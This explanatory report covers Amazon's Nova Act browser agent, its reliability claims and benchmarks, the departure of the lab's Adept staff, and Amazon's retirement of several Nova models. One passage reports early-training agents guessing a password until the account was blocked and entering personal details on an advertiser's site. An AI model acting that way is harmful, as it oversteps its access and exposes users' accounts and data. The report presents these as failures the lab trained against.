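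These benchmarks test single interactions. Amazon chose them for that reason, arguing that developers could combine reliable interactions into reliable tasks. It also reported scores above 90% on internal tests of elements that agents often fail to handle, such as date pickers and pop-ups. It said the best systems of the time scored only 30% to 60% on complete browser tasks.

### Why 98% per step is not enough

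Most of the difference between those two sets of figures comes from multiplying the success rates of individual steps. If an agent completes each step with probability *p*, the steps fail independently, and a single error ruins the task, then the probability of completing a task of *n* steps is *p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To complete 90% of 20-step tasks, it needs to get about 99.5% of steps right (0.9^(1/20)), which means making one error in about 190 steps instead of one in 50.

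| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

Real agents do not meet these assumptions, partly because they can repair some of their errors. Nova Act looks at the page again after every action, so it can notice that it has opened the wrong menu and go back. An agent with a 98% success rate per step that repaired three quarters of its errors would effectively succeed at 99.5% of steps and complete about 90% of 20-step tasks.

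But some errors are permanent, and others lead to worse ones. Mishra showed an agent from an early training run that had to submit an expense report. It entered the right amount, but its session had expired and it had to sign in again. It did not have the password, so it kept guessing until the site blocked the account. In another run it clicked a "submit" button in an advertisement, landed on a different website and began entering personal details there. In both cases one problem made every later step more likely to go wrong, so the errors were not independent.

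Errors also cluster by website. An agent that cannot operate a particular date picker will probably fail on every site that uses it. Under the simple formula, trying a 20-step task a second time would raise the chance of success from 67% to 89%, but if the date picker caused the first failure, the second attempt may fail too. Clustering also means that an agent with the same average success rate per step completes more tasks, because its errors fall on fewer of them. If an agent never fails on half its tasks and succeeds at 96% of steps on the other half, its average per step is still 98%, but it completes 72% of 20-step tasks instead of 67%.

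By mid-2026 the lab was training agents to handle these situations. It put slow pages, pop-ups and expired sessions into the gyms, and let agents try to recover from errors that a normal training system would have erased by restarting. It also penalized dangerous actions, even if the task ended well. Mishra showed a later run in which the agent avoided the advertisement and asked the user to sign in. This was one example, and he gave no overall success rate.

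### Results on REAL Bench

REAL Bench tests agents on 112 everyday tasks, carried out from start to finish on copies of 11 well-known websites, according to *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025). The copies include "Omnizon" for Amazon and "Udriver" for Uber. A program checks whether the agent made the right changes to the site, and a language model grades tasks that ask for information.

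At Nova Act's general release in December 2025, Amazon reported that it did better than other models on both versions of REAL Bench and on WorkArena L1, a test on the business software platform ServiceNow. The announcement's text does not give the scores. At re:Invent, the lab's staff said the models Nova Act had beaten included Anthropic's Haiku, which was of similar size, and the much larger Sonnet.

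Judging by other teams' results at the time, Nova Act could have led the REAL benchmark while still failing many of its tasks. The best general models, with only simple software around them, had completed at most about 41% of the tasks. The study that reported this figure also tested its own agent, Altrina, with several underlying models. Altrina averaged 40.3%, or 44.1% when it could use a memory of procedures from earlier tasks.

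REAL scores warrant caution for two reasons. First, teams can grade the same attempt differently. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, used REAL's language-model grader for all 112 tasks because it found that grader more accurate than the built-in program. Second, Amazon trained Nova Act on simulated websites with automatic checks, and REAL works the same way. Even if the training included none of the benchmark's sites, it may have helped Nova Act more on REAL than it would on the live web.

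Live websites have their own problems as tests. *WebForge* (2026), a paper on browser benchmarks, cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks on real sites stopped working within a year. It also cites a study in which the language model GPT-4o, acting as judge, agreed with people only 68% of the time. Simulated sites avoid the first problem, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a benchmark with 1,800 tasks on ten simulated sites, warns that the same agent may still act differently from one run to the next. For this reason, AWS typically averages Nova Act's scores over five runs.

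### What did "90% reliability" mean?

The number Amazon used most in selling Nova Act was 90%. Amazon's *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production* first gave it in mid-2025 as the start-to-finish success rate on early business customers' tasks. In the press release for Nova Act's general release, Amazon (2025) again applied it to "workflows built by early customers". But on the company's technical blog, AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* claimed "over 90% task reliability at scale" without mentioning whose tasks they were.

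The difference matters because these customers had chosen their own tasks. They could rewrite the instructions until the agent worked and drop any task it kept failing. The 90% therefore applies to the tasks they kept, and a new customer should expect a lower rate on the first attempt. Amazon did not say how many customers, tasks or attempts the figure covered. AWS defines a task as successful if the agent completes it as instructed, meets safety standards and makes no errors that need a person to step in, but it tells customers to measure reliability for themselves.

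Even so, the claim shows that multiplying a click-test score across steps can badly underestimate a working system's success rate. At the 93.9% that Nova Act scored on text elements in March 2025, a 20-step task would succeed only 28% of the time. By the same formula, completing 90% of such tasks would require errors to be about 12 times rarer. Some of the improvement probably came from better models and some from choosing suitable tasks. Many steps on ordinary websites are also easier than a benchmark question, and the agent could repair some mistakes. The comparison is rough because Amazon did not give the length of its customers' tasks.

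In Amazon's longest published example, an agent took 93 steps to carry out a single command. The example came from a system that Rackspace Technology and Alvee Health were building to register people for public benefits. To complete 90% of tasks that long, an agent would need to succeed at about 99.9% of steps, assuming each step succeeds or fails independently. One successful run shows that the agent could complete such a task, but not how often it would.

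Whether 90% is good enough depends on how serious the failures are. One of Amazon's demonstrations in March 2025 was an agent that ordered a salad every Tuesday. At 90%, it would get about five orders wrong in a year, which most people could tolerate. VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act* quoted a harsher example, an agent that is supposed to update a sales record but deletes the database one time in ten, which would make it unusable.

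Some customers needed much more than 90% reliability. Sola Systems, a startup that automates office work, ran processes hundreds of thousands of times a month. At 90%, every 100,000 runs would produce 10,000 failures. Sola reported close to 100% reliability for some of its clients, according to the summary of the re:Invent talk. Amazon's satellite internet business, Amazon Leo, reduced the risk of failure in its website tests by having Nova Act work out each test once. The system then replayed the recorded actions without using the model unless the page changed. The replays were three times faster. Amazon chose which customers to feature, but their accounts make technical sense because a model that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to make a mistake.

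### Computer use by 2026

All of these scores date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Barth (2026) described the change from inside the lab in *Perception Agents*, a talk on July 1, three weeks before the layoffs. A year earlier, the hard problem had been getting an agent to find and click a button, but now agents could operate browsers and were starting to operate desktop programs. By that account, the skill Amazon measured in March 2025 no longer separates good agents from bad ones, and Nova Act's narrow lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CUA does not show how it would compare with their successors.

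Barth said that clicking had turned out to be the easy part, and that "the actual work" was still unsolved. She gave the example of preparing for a new colleague's first day, which involves setting up accounts, adding the person to a Slack channel and arranging introductions. An agent could click every button correctly and still introduce the newcomer to the wrong people. In its last months, the lab had begun to work on checking whether the result of a task was right. Amazon's *Introducing the perception agent harness with annotation and verification* describes open-source tools for building and testing web applications, which the lab released in May 2026. One tool first checks a page's appearance against fixed rules, without using AI, and then has an agent go through the application as a human tester would.

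## What became of the lab's people and its agent research?

By February 2026, five months before Amazon closed the AGI Lab, four of the five Adept co-founders it had hired had left or announced they were leaving. Amazon was still offering Nova Act in October, after the lab had closed. Much less is known about where the rest of the staff went or whether anyone at Amazon is carrying on their research.

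### The co-founders

When David Luan announced his departure, GeekWire checked LinkedIn profiles to see what had happened to the others who came with him.

| Co-founder | Time at Amazon | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Erich Elsen | Four months | Principal research scientist at Databricks, a data and AI company |
| Augustus Odena | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
| Maxwell Nye | About a year | Research scientist at Meta |
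| David Luan | About 20 months | Leaving Amazon |
| Kelsey Szot | Still there | AGI team at Amazon |

After the lab lost its leader in February, Bryan Silverthorn, a director of applied science who had also come from Adept, was still leading Amazon's research on training agent models, the lab's central work. GeekWire's check predates the July layoffs, so it doesn't show whether Szot or Silverthorn still works at Amazon.

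The Information reported in July that more than a dozen of the Adept hires had left. If about 40 people moved from Adept, as the most consistent figures suggest, Amazon had lost roughly a third of them in two years, before it closed the lab. Four of those who left were co-founders. Published accounts do not cover where the others, at least nine people, went.

### Why Luan left

Luan wrote on LinkedIn that he could have taken on more areas at Amazon, but with AGI "so close", he had decided to "spend 100% of my time on teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". He said he was leaving "to cook up something new" and had "a bet for what's next", but did not say what the bet was. He has apparently not announced a new company since.

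This is hard to reconcile with his defense of the Adept deal six months earlier, which he based on the need for enormous computing clusters. He gave up access to Amazon's clusters when he left. He may have expected to raise a lot of money, or his new idea may need less computing power than the old ones.

Luan had also recently changed managers, from Rohit Prasad to Peter DeSantis. People often leave when a new boss has different priorities, but there is no evidence of a dispute. CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs* prints longer extracts from Luan's post, in which he thanked both men, said the team would be "in great hands" with DeSantis and called the decision hard. Public farewells are usually warm, so this is weak evidence either way. Amazon declined to comment beyond the post.

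### The staff affected in July

Amazon did not say how many of the people affected by the closure found other roles in the company, or whether any joined Frontier Model Research.

There are reasons to think some of the lab's people joined Frontier Model Research, though no published account names anyone who did. Pieter Abbeel, who runs that team, knew the lab well. He had signed its founding statement with Luan in December 2024, when Amazon described him as an Amazon Scholar working on robotics. The lab's people had also spent a year and a half training models with reinforcement learning, experience that would be useful to any team building a frontier model. The Next Web reported that DeSantis had been concentrating talent on fewer projects since he took over, but he could have drawn that talent from the teams that built the discontinued Nova models.

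The 90 days of pay for US staff whose jobs were cut on July 22 ended on October 20, so anyone from the lab on those terms has presumably found another job at Amazon or left.

CRN reported in February that the lab's staff worked in Boston as well as San Francisco, but in July Amazon confirmed only the closure of the San Francisco site. It is also unclear whether the Boston staff lost their jobs in the same round of cuts or moved to another part of the AGI organization.

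### Nova Act since the closure

Three days after Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of Nova, the company published a guide to the products it still offered. As of its October 22, 2026 update, the guide still includes Nova Act and gives no end date for it. The agent still runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite, one of the few Nova models that Amazon said it would keep.

But a product can stay on sale for years after its developer stops improving it. The lab was still working on Nova Act in the months before it closed. By June 2026, AWS's *Nova Act model version selection* listed version 1.1 as a preview and version 1.0, from December 2, 2025, as the only numbered stable version.

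Customers can pin their agent to one stable version or have it move automatically to the latest stable one. The automatic setting never switches to a preview. Unless AWS has released a newer stable version since June, every customer who has not opted into the preview is using a year-old model.

Amazon's October guide gives weak evidence that development of Nova Act has slowed. In July the company said it was keeping a speech model called Nova 2 Sonic, and by October it was selling Nova 2.5 Sonic, so it has kept improving at least one of the products it retained. The guide announced no comparable update to Nova Act. It still advertised "more than 90% reliability", the figure Amazon had used since mid-2025, although agents in general had become much better since then. However, companies do leave old marketing copy in place, and the guide gives no version number for Nova Act.

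AWS promises to support each stable version for at least a year. For version 1.0, that minimum ended on December 2, 2026. AWS may well support it for longer. It could also retire version 1.0 but keep the service running by moving customers to a successor, though some of them would have to test their instructions again on the new model.

It is unclear which team is now responsible for Nova Act. In February, GeekWire reported that the AGI team under DeSantis was responsible for its technology. The AGI organization still exists, so it is the most likely owner, but an AWS team could have taken over Nova Act because it is sold as an AWS service. Amazon did not name a team in the October guide.

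No good figure exists for how many people use Nova Act. Luan named Hertz, the password manager 1Password and Amazon's own online store as customers. The figure of more than 50,000 customers in Amazon's guide covers the whole Nova range, and most of them may never have used Nova Act.

### Amazon's other work on agents

When Amazon confirmed the closure, GeekWire noted that AWS was still adding agent products and listed Bedrock AgentCore, Kiro, Quick, Continuum and Transform. The first three are the most likely to overlap with the lab's work, but none is a straightforward replacement for Nova Act.

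AgentCore is a set of services for running agents, including a hosted browser that they can control. Customers choose which model the agent uses, so AgentCore is more of a complement to Nova Act than a rival. A developer can use AWS's tools to package a finished Nova Act program in a container, along with everything it needs to run, and then deploy it through Bedrock. Kiro is for writing software rather than operating it.

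Quick is the closest to what Adept originally wanted to build, an "AI teammate" for office workers. Thakkar (2026) presented it in *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* as a single workspace that people share with agents. On November 30 AWS extended it to HP computers, shared documents and systems used in particular industries. The similar aim doesn't show that Quick uses the lab's technology, though. An agent can get information from another program through a direct connection, without looking at a screen, and it then needs little of what the lab worked on.

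GeekWire did not connect any of these products to the lab's research. The closest thing to a link is that Nova Forge, according to Amazon's guide, gives customers reinforcement learning "gyms" for training their own models. The lab also trained Nova Act in gyms, but "gym" is a standard term in the field, and Amazon does not say who built the ones in Nova Forge.

AWS is also spending $1 billion to place its engineers inside businesses that are building agents. Nova Act's customers, who had to do much of the planning themselves, could have used this help. The engineers can make agents more useful without new research on training agents, and they can use other developers' models.

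The lab's research could also have ended up in Ergo. The gyms would have been easy to reuse, since their verifiers can reward any model. But skill at operating a browser would not show that Ergo learned in the lab's gyms. OpenAI and Anthropic had both trained models to use computers by early 2025, and Abbeel's team could have started afresh as they did. An account from Amazon of how it trained Ergo to use software would be better evidence.

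People outside Amazon can also use some of the research, because the lab published methods and tools in its last months. But a team following the same approach would still have to build its own gyms, which probably took the most work.

### Do Adept's people and technology drive computer use at every major lab?

In his farewell post, Luan wrote that Adept had gone "all-in on agents before anyone else" and that its "tech/people now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". If he was right, the closure matters less than it seems, because other labs would already be using most of what Adept's team knew.

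The known careers support only a small part of this claim. Among the large AI developers, former Adept staff are known to have gone to Amazon and Meta. Odena and Nye are research scientists at Meta, but their job titles do not show that they work on computer use, let alone lead it. Elsen went to Databricks, which is not usually counted among the major labs. None of the five co-founders who joined Amazon had a known post at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in February 2026.

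The dates are a bigger problem for the claim. When Amazon launched Nova Act in March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic already had computer-use models, and Amazon compared Nova Act with them. Luan, Szot, Odena and Nye were still at Amazon then, or had only just left, and Elsen had been there until late 2024, so they could not have led the work on those first rival models. Other former Adept employees might have, since some left before the Amazon deal and at least nine of those who left after it are unaccounted for. Luan would know where his former colleagues work and may have had some of these people in mind, but he did not name them.

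The case is weaker still for the technology. Adept was free to license the same models and data to others, but Amazon is the only major lab known to have licensed them. Rivals may have learned from Adept's open-source models or its early demonstrations that a model could operate office software. That would be influence, but "drive" suggests that the rivals' systems depend on what Adept made.

Luan also had a reason to put the claim strongly, because he was about to start something new and would probably need investors and staff. It is easy to believe the more modest claim that Adept was early and that people who trained there now work at several AI companies. But there is no public evidence that they lead computer-use research at all of the major labs.

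## Which models did Amazon retire, and how good were they?

Nova Act outlasted the lab that built it, but in September 2026 AWS shut down Nova's image generator, video generator and first speech model. It had also scheduled a shutdown that month for Premier, the most capable first-generation Nova model. Amazon had sold Nova mainly on price and speed. Its newest small model compared well with others in its class, but its best models trailed the leading ones of their time.

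### How the family grew

Amazon announced six Nova models in December 2024. Four of them answer in text (Amazon, 2024). Micro accepts only text, while Lite, Pro and Premier also accept images and video. The other two were Canvas, which makes images, and Reel, which makes short videos. Premier did not go on sale until April 2025.

Amazon claimed that Nova was 75% cheaper than the best-performing competitors (Goldman, 2024, *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan*). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argued that "the cost of compute really matters" once organizations use AI on a large scale. Amazon also wanted models for its own teams. Rohit Prasad told Goldman that the advertising business needed to generate videos, which to his knowledge Anthropic's models could not do.

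In April 2025 Amazon added Sonic, which listens and replies in speech. It ran in Alexa+, the new version of Amazon's voice assistant. Sonic was 80% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-4o for real-time conversation, according to Maginative's *Amazon Unveils Nova Sonic, Its Most Humanlike Voice AI Yet*.

Premier, released the same month, was meant for complex work with many steps or very long documents, and for *distillation*, in which developers use a large model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) describes how the company used Premier to teach Pro to choose software tools and send them correct instructions. Pro's accuracy at this rose by 20%, and it matched Premier while remaining faster and cheaper.

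Nova 2 followed on December 2, 2025. Its text models could reason through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and developers could choose how much reasoning to pay for. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) described Nova 2 Lite as a fast, cheap model for everyday work and Nova 2 Pro as Amazon's most intelligent model. Pro was only a preview, an early version for customers to test.

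Nova 2 Omni, also in preview, accepted text, images, video and speech, and produced text and images. AWS wanted it to replace combinations of specialized models, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). For example, a retailer could give it a product catalog and get back a marketing campaign. Amazon also launched Nova 2 Sonic, a speech model, and Nova Forge, a customization service.

### What Amazon retired and what it kept

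The table combines AWS's status pages for models on Bedrock, as of early November 2026, with Amazon's October product guide.

| Model or service | Released | Main use | Status by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | April 2025 | Complex tasks, distillation | Scheduled to shut down September 14; missing from Bedrock's list |
| Nova Sonic | April 2025 | Spoken conversation | Shut down September 14 |
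| Nova Canvas | December 2024 | Making images | Shut down September 30 |
| Nova Reel | December 2024 | Making short videos | Shut down September 30 |
| Nova 2 Omni | December 2025 (preview) | Mixed media | No published shutdown date; missing from Bedrock's list |
| Nova 2 Pro | December 2025 (preview) | Complex tasks | No published shutdown date; missing from Bedrock's list |
| Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | December 2024 | Text; Lite and Pro also take images and video | Available, with no shutdown date |
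| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | Everyday reasoning | Available, with no shutdown date |
| Nova 2 Sonic | December 2025 | Spoken conversation | Available, alongside the newer Nova 2.5 Sonic |
| Nova Forge | December 2025 | Building custom models | Available |
| Nova Act | December 2025 (full release) | Browser agents | Available |

Business Insider reported on July 28 that Amazon had begun to deprecate Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel. Some later accounts obscured the source of the news. The Next Web credited Reuters with reporting that a new model would appear at re:Invent, but Reuters had taken this from Business Insider. Li (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cited only unnamed reports.

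AWS had scheduled most of these shutdowns months before the July news. It marked Premier and the first Sonic as *Legacy*, the formal stage before a shutdown, on March 13, and did the same for Canvas and Reel on March 30. A copy of AWS's *Model lifecycle* from May already gives all four shutdown dates. Amazon therefore decided to retire these models before the July reorganization, although it may have been planning both at the same time. Omni was the more surprising name in Business Insider's report, because it was less than eight months old and had never appeared on AWS's retirement schedule.

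Shutting down an old AI model is routine. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as shut down on October 14, 2026, and gives March 2027 shutdown dates for many models from Meta, Google, Mistral and others. According to the page, developers usually retire a model once they have a newer version. That fits the first Sonic, which Nova 2 Sonic had already replaced.

It doesn't fit Canvas or Reel, because Amazon offered no newer version of either. Omni could make images, so Amazon may have expected it to replace Canvas when it scheduled the shutdown in March. By July, Omni's developers were also giving it less attention. Reel had no apparent successor, since Omni could take in video but not produce it.

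Press accounts of the July changes generally left out Nova 2 Pro, which should have been the most important model in the new generation. In its October guide, Amazon called Nova Pro its "most capable multimodal model." This was almost certainly the December 2024 model, by then nearly two years old, because AWS's *Models at a glance* lists Nova Pro but not Nova 2 Pro. Amazon had either quietly dropped Nova 2 Pro or never brought it out of preview.

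The records for Premier are inconsistent. The September copy of AWS's *Nova Premier* gives a shutdown date of September 14 but also includes a promise that the model will not shut down before October 31. AWS calculated the later date from an October 2025 launch, probably in error, since Premier came out in April 2025. By November, Premier had disappeared from AWS's tables of planned and completed shutdowns. The general list of Bedrock models also omitted Premier, though it still included Canvas and Reel, which had definitely shut down. Premier probably shut down on schedule, but the tables do not confirm it.

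Of the models Amazon kept, Sonic has the best record of continued work. AWS's *Release notes* describe updates to Nova 2 Sonic in March and May 2026. The March update reduced how often it spoke words that were not in its intended reply. Nova 2.5 Sonic was out by October. AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* still listed the Lite model as active in November, but the period of at least a year that AWS had guaranteed it on Bedrock ended on December 2.

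### What "keep the lights on" meant for customers

The Decoder wrote that the four models in "keep the lights on" mode would stay online for existing customers. This was true on July 28, but readers could have assumed the models would stay online for years. Premier was scheduled to shut down 48 days later, and Canvas and Reel 64 days later.

eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) gave customers more useful advice. It separated Amazon's internal decision to stop improving a model from AWS's formal schedule for removing it, and told customers to finish testing replacements before September. They could not safely wait for the new frontier model, because Amazon had not confirmed its date, price or abilities.

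Under AWS's rules, a retirement goes through these stages:

1. AWS marks the model as Legacy, normally at least six months before the shutdown. New customers can no longer use it, and existing ones may lose access if they leave it idle for 15 days.
2. Customers can keep using versions they have already customized, but they cannot start training new ones or reserve new computing capacity for the model.
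3. After at least three months, the developer may raise the price. Amazon listed no date for this stage for any of its retiring Nova models.
4. On the shutdown date the model stops answering. Customers have to change their own software to call another one, because AWS does not switch them automatically.

Reel has already reached the last stage. Any program that still calls it gets an error message, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*. Amazon had reportedly stopped investing in Omni without giving its users a date to plan around.

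Amazon's reply on July 28 treated the retirements as normal upkeep. According to Li, a company spokesperson promised to keep supporting the models that customers rely on and said Amazon gives customers clear migration paths. MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026) also reported that Amazon promised guidance and migration paths.

Amazon supported its retired models for a reasonable time by industry standards. Canvas and Reel ran for almost 22 months, and Premier had been available for more than 16 months by its scheduled shutdown. AWS guarantees 12 months, and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 17 months on Bedrock.

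The promise of a migration path is less well supported. Customers of Premier and the first Sonic could move to another Nova model. However, AWS's *Nova Canvas* lists a shutdown date but no recommended replacement. Customers could stay with AWS, since Bedrock offers Stability AI's image models and Luma AI's video model, Ray2, but they would have to rewrite their instructions for another company's model and check that the results were acceptable.

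### What did it cost to switch to Nova 2 Lite?

Five days after it marked Premier as Legacy, AWS recommended Nova 2 Lite as the replacement for Premier, Pro and the original Lite. AWS's *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) claims that Nova 2 Lite is better than Premier at multi-step problems, costs a seventh as much and runs up to five times faster.

Customers pay for these models by the *token*, a piece of text often shorter than a word, with separate prices for the text they send and the text they get back. The table shows what 1,000 requests would cost if each sent 10,000 tokens, roughly a long report, and got back 1,000 tokens. The Premier prices come from *Nova Premier*, an independent listing. The other prices come from AWS.

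| Model | Price per million tokens sent | Price per million tokens returned | Cost of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | $0.06 | $0.24 | $0.84 |
| Nova 2 Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| Nova Pro | $0.80 | $3.20 | $11.20 |
| Nova Premier | $2.50 | $12.50 | $37.50 |

Premier's customers would save about as much as AWS claimed, and Pro's customers would pay about half as much as before. Users of the original Lite would pay more than six times as much after the switch, which AWS called a "direct upgrade". They would get a better model that could read over three times as much text at once, but a company sorting millions of simple messages may not need either improvement. The original Lite was still on Bedrock in November.

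These figures exclude the tokens Nova 2 Lite produces while reasoning, which AWS charges for even though customers cannot read them. AWS advised customers leaving Pro or Premier to test Nova 2 Lite with reasoning switched on. In this example, Nova 2 Lite would cost as much as Pro if it used about 2,300 reasoning tokens per request, and as much as Premier if it used about 12,800. Customers leaving Premier would therefore probably still save money, but those leaving Pro might not.

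### How did Nova compare with its rivals?

Amazon made modest claims for Premier when it came out. Neowin's *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model* reported that, by Amazon's own account, Premier equaled or beat comparable models on about half the benchmarks. Amazon compared it with non-reasoning models and left the newest ones from OpenAI and Google out of its table. Amazon also called Premier the fastest and most cost-effective model of its intelligence level, but only among those on Bedrock.

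Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines scores from several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the index scores from around the launch of Nova 2 in December 2025. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, but the scores come from Artificial Analysis.

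| Model | Intelligence Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3 Pro Preview (the leader) | 73 |
| Nova 2 Pro Preview, medium reasoning | 62 |
| Nova 2 Pro Preview, no reasoning | 42 |
| Nova Premier | 32 |

Premier scored less than half as much as the leader, which was 41 points ahead. Premier was more than seven months old by then, so the gap was probably smaller at its release. Nova 2 Pro scored 30 points more than Premier with reasoning, but only ten more without it. Artificial Analysis had not yet tested Nova 2 Pro at its highest reasoning setting, which might have brought it closer to the leader.

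Nova 2 Pro was especially good at some skills that agents need. It tied for first, at 93%, on τ²-Bench Telecom, which tests whether an agent can handle customer service requests using software tools. On IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, it scored 79%, compared with 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It also cost half as much as Premier for tokens sent and 20% less for tokens returned.

In Amazon's own tests, Nova 2 Pro was about level with the best models. It equaled or beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16 and GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. But it trailed Gemini by 11 points on the independent index, which suggests that Amazon's choice of benchmarks slightly favored its own model.

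Few customers could benefit. *Amazon Steps Forward* reported that early access to Nova 2 Pro and Omni came through Nova Forge, which cost $100,000 a year. Amazon had built a model fairly close to the frontier of December 2025, but by the following autumn it was no longer on Bedrock's list.

Nova 2 Lite, which anyone could use, competed against smaller models. It matched or beat Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini on most of the benchmarks reported at its launch. AWS reported that it scored 76% on τ²-Bench Telecom, well below Nova 2 Pro, and cited Artificial Analysis as finding it fast and above average in intelligence for its class. The text model Amazon kept was therefore competitive in its class but far from the frontier.

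Most independent evidence on the first generation dates from when its models were already old. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Nova Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave Nova Pro a score of 13. Artificial Analysis gave Micro, which cost about a twentieth as much, a score of 10. By August, Artificial Analysis' *Nova Pro* estimated Pro's score at only 7. A drop like that comes mainly from the index's makers revising it as models improve, so none of these scores can be compared with Premier's 32. The scores of 13 and 10 do suggest that Pro's higher price bought little extra ability on text problems, although Pro could also handle images and video.

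The April figures also show that Nova had lost much of its price advantage. Micro cost four cents per million input tokens, yet Artificial Analysis called it "particularly expensive" for its class, where the average price rounded to zero. Many models in that class are probably open-weight and available free from at least one provider. Micro's low price no longer set it apart, though Amazon could still charge for speed and the convenience of Bedrock.

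The index tests only text answers, so it doesn't measure the quality of Canvas, Reel or Sonic. Amazon reported that in its own test, listeners preferred Nova 2 Sonic to rival speech models from OpenAI and Google in most of Sonic's seven languages.

### Who used Nova?

Amazon counted more than 50,000 Nova customers, but that count doesn't measure how much they used the models, or which ones. The best examples of regular use come from AWS's migration guide. Siemens ran its global search on Nova 2 Lite and reported a 300% improvement in speed and a 70% cut in costs. The security company Trellix used the model to classify threats and reported a 39% improvement in accuracy. AWS used it in Transform, its service for modernizing old software, and measured up to 60% more efficient tool use.

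AWS selected these cases and did not name the model Siemens had used before. Replacing a large model with a small one can cut costs a great deal, whichever company makes the small one. All three cases involve Nova 2 Lite, so they provide no evidence about demand for the models Amazon retired.

Amazon's own teams were potentially large users of Nova. The company had about 1,000 generative AI applications in progress when Nova launched. But Jassy said at the time that its developers were also using Claude, Meta's Llama and models from Mistral, so Nova had competition even inside Amazon. Amazon's advertising business, one of the original reasons for building a video model, may still use Reel internally despite the Bedrock shutdowns.

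The Next Web wrote that Nova had proved expensive to run for the value it returned, but gave no figures. This could be true even of models with low prices, because customers' payments may not cover the cost of running and improving a model that few of them use.

Several employees complained that Amazon had disclosed almost nothing about Nova's future and that people inside the company were also unsure where the products were going, according to Li. The employees were unnamed and spoke within days of a round of layoffs, when morale was probably low. But Amazon's handling of Omni and Nova 2 Pro supports their complaint. It presented both as major advances in December 2025, and eleven months later it had not fully released either model or published a shutdown date for either.

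## Why put everything into one model?

Amazon's focus on a single model grew out of a reorganization it announced on December 17, 2025, two weeks after launching Nova 2. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told staff that Rohit Prasad was leaving and that Peter DeSantis would lead a new organization covering AI models, chips and quantum computing. Jassy also put Pieter Abbeel in charge of frontier model research.

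### The December 2025 reorganization

DeSantis took over the AGI organization and its Nova models, the teams that design Trainium and Amazon's other chips, and the quantum computing researchers. The AGI organization was also responsible for the models behind Alexa, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025).

DeSantis had spent 27 years at Amazon, mostly building its cloud business. In the message Amazon published, Jassy credited him with launching EC2, the service that rents out computing power, and with the 2015 purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs. Prasad had come from Alexa. Goldman reported that almost all the AGI effort's leaders were former Alexa executives when he took it over, and that two years of press coverage had suggested it was falling behind. His departure was still somewhat surprising, because he had just been at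 re:Invent discussing the new Nova models.

Jassy's main reason for the change was "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". He said DeSantis would bring "unified focus" to these technologies, but he did not announce that Amazon would cut its range of models. He praised Prasad's group for building twelve foundation models in two years and did not tell staff that Nova had fallen behind.

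Jassy described Abbeel's group as "the team that builds the base model". A base model is the result of the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then turns it into a product. Abbeel, who had joined through the Covariant deal, was therefore taking over the core of Amazon's model work but not the whole product range. He also continued to work with Amazon's robotics team.

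It is unclear how new Frontier Model Research (FMR) was. Jassy described it as an existing team, but Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, wrote that Amazon assembled it 11 months before Ergo, which would put its formation around January 2026. Both would be right if Abbeel inherited a small group and then enlarged it.

FMR's job also seems to have grown. It signed the announcement of Ergo, a finished product and not just a base model. Some of the people Amazon laid off in July had worked on post-training elsewhere in the AGI organization, so Amazon may have moved that work to FMR, though it has not confirmed this.

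### What DeSantis admitted in June

In June 2026 DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier for the very ...", according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. He hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year". eWeek quoted him saying that Amazon wanted to build one of the "most capable intelligent models out there".

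Outsiders already knew about the gap. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the leading models, Axios wrote that Amazon had no flagship directly comparable to either. But DeSantis was in charge of Amazon's models when he described the gap, about a month before the layoffs. His remarks give a clearer motive for the July decisions than Amazon's statements that month, which did not mention that its models were behind.

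Being behind is a good reason to change something, but it does not prove that Amazon had been building too many models. Amazon may have fallen behind because it lacked good training data or experienced researchers, or because it started late. Goldman recalled a 2024 Fortune report that Alexa's troubles were partly due to a lack of adequate data. Concentrating on one model would do little to fix that. DeSantis's plan for catching up, as The Next Web described it, relied on custom chips, data from Amazon's retail and logistics business, and the size of the combined engineering team.

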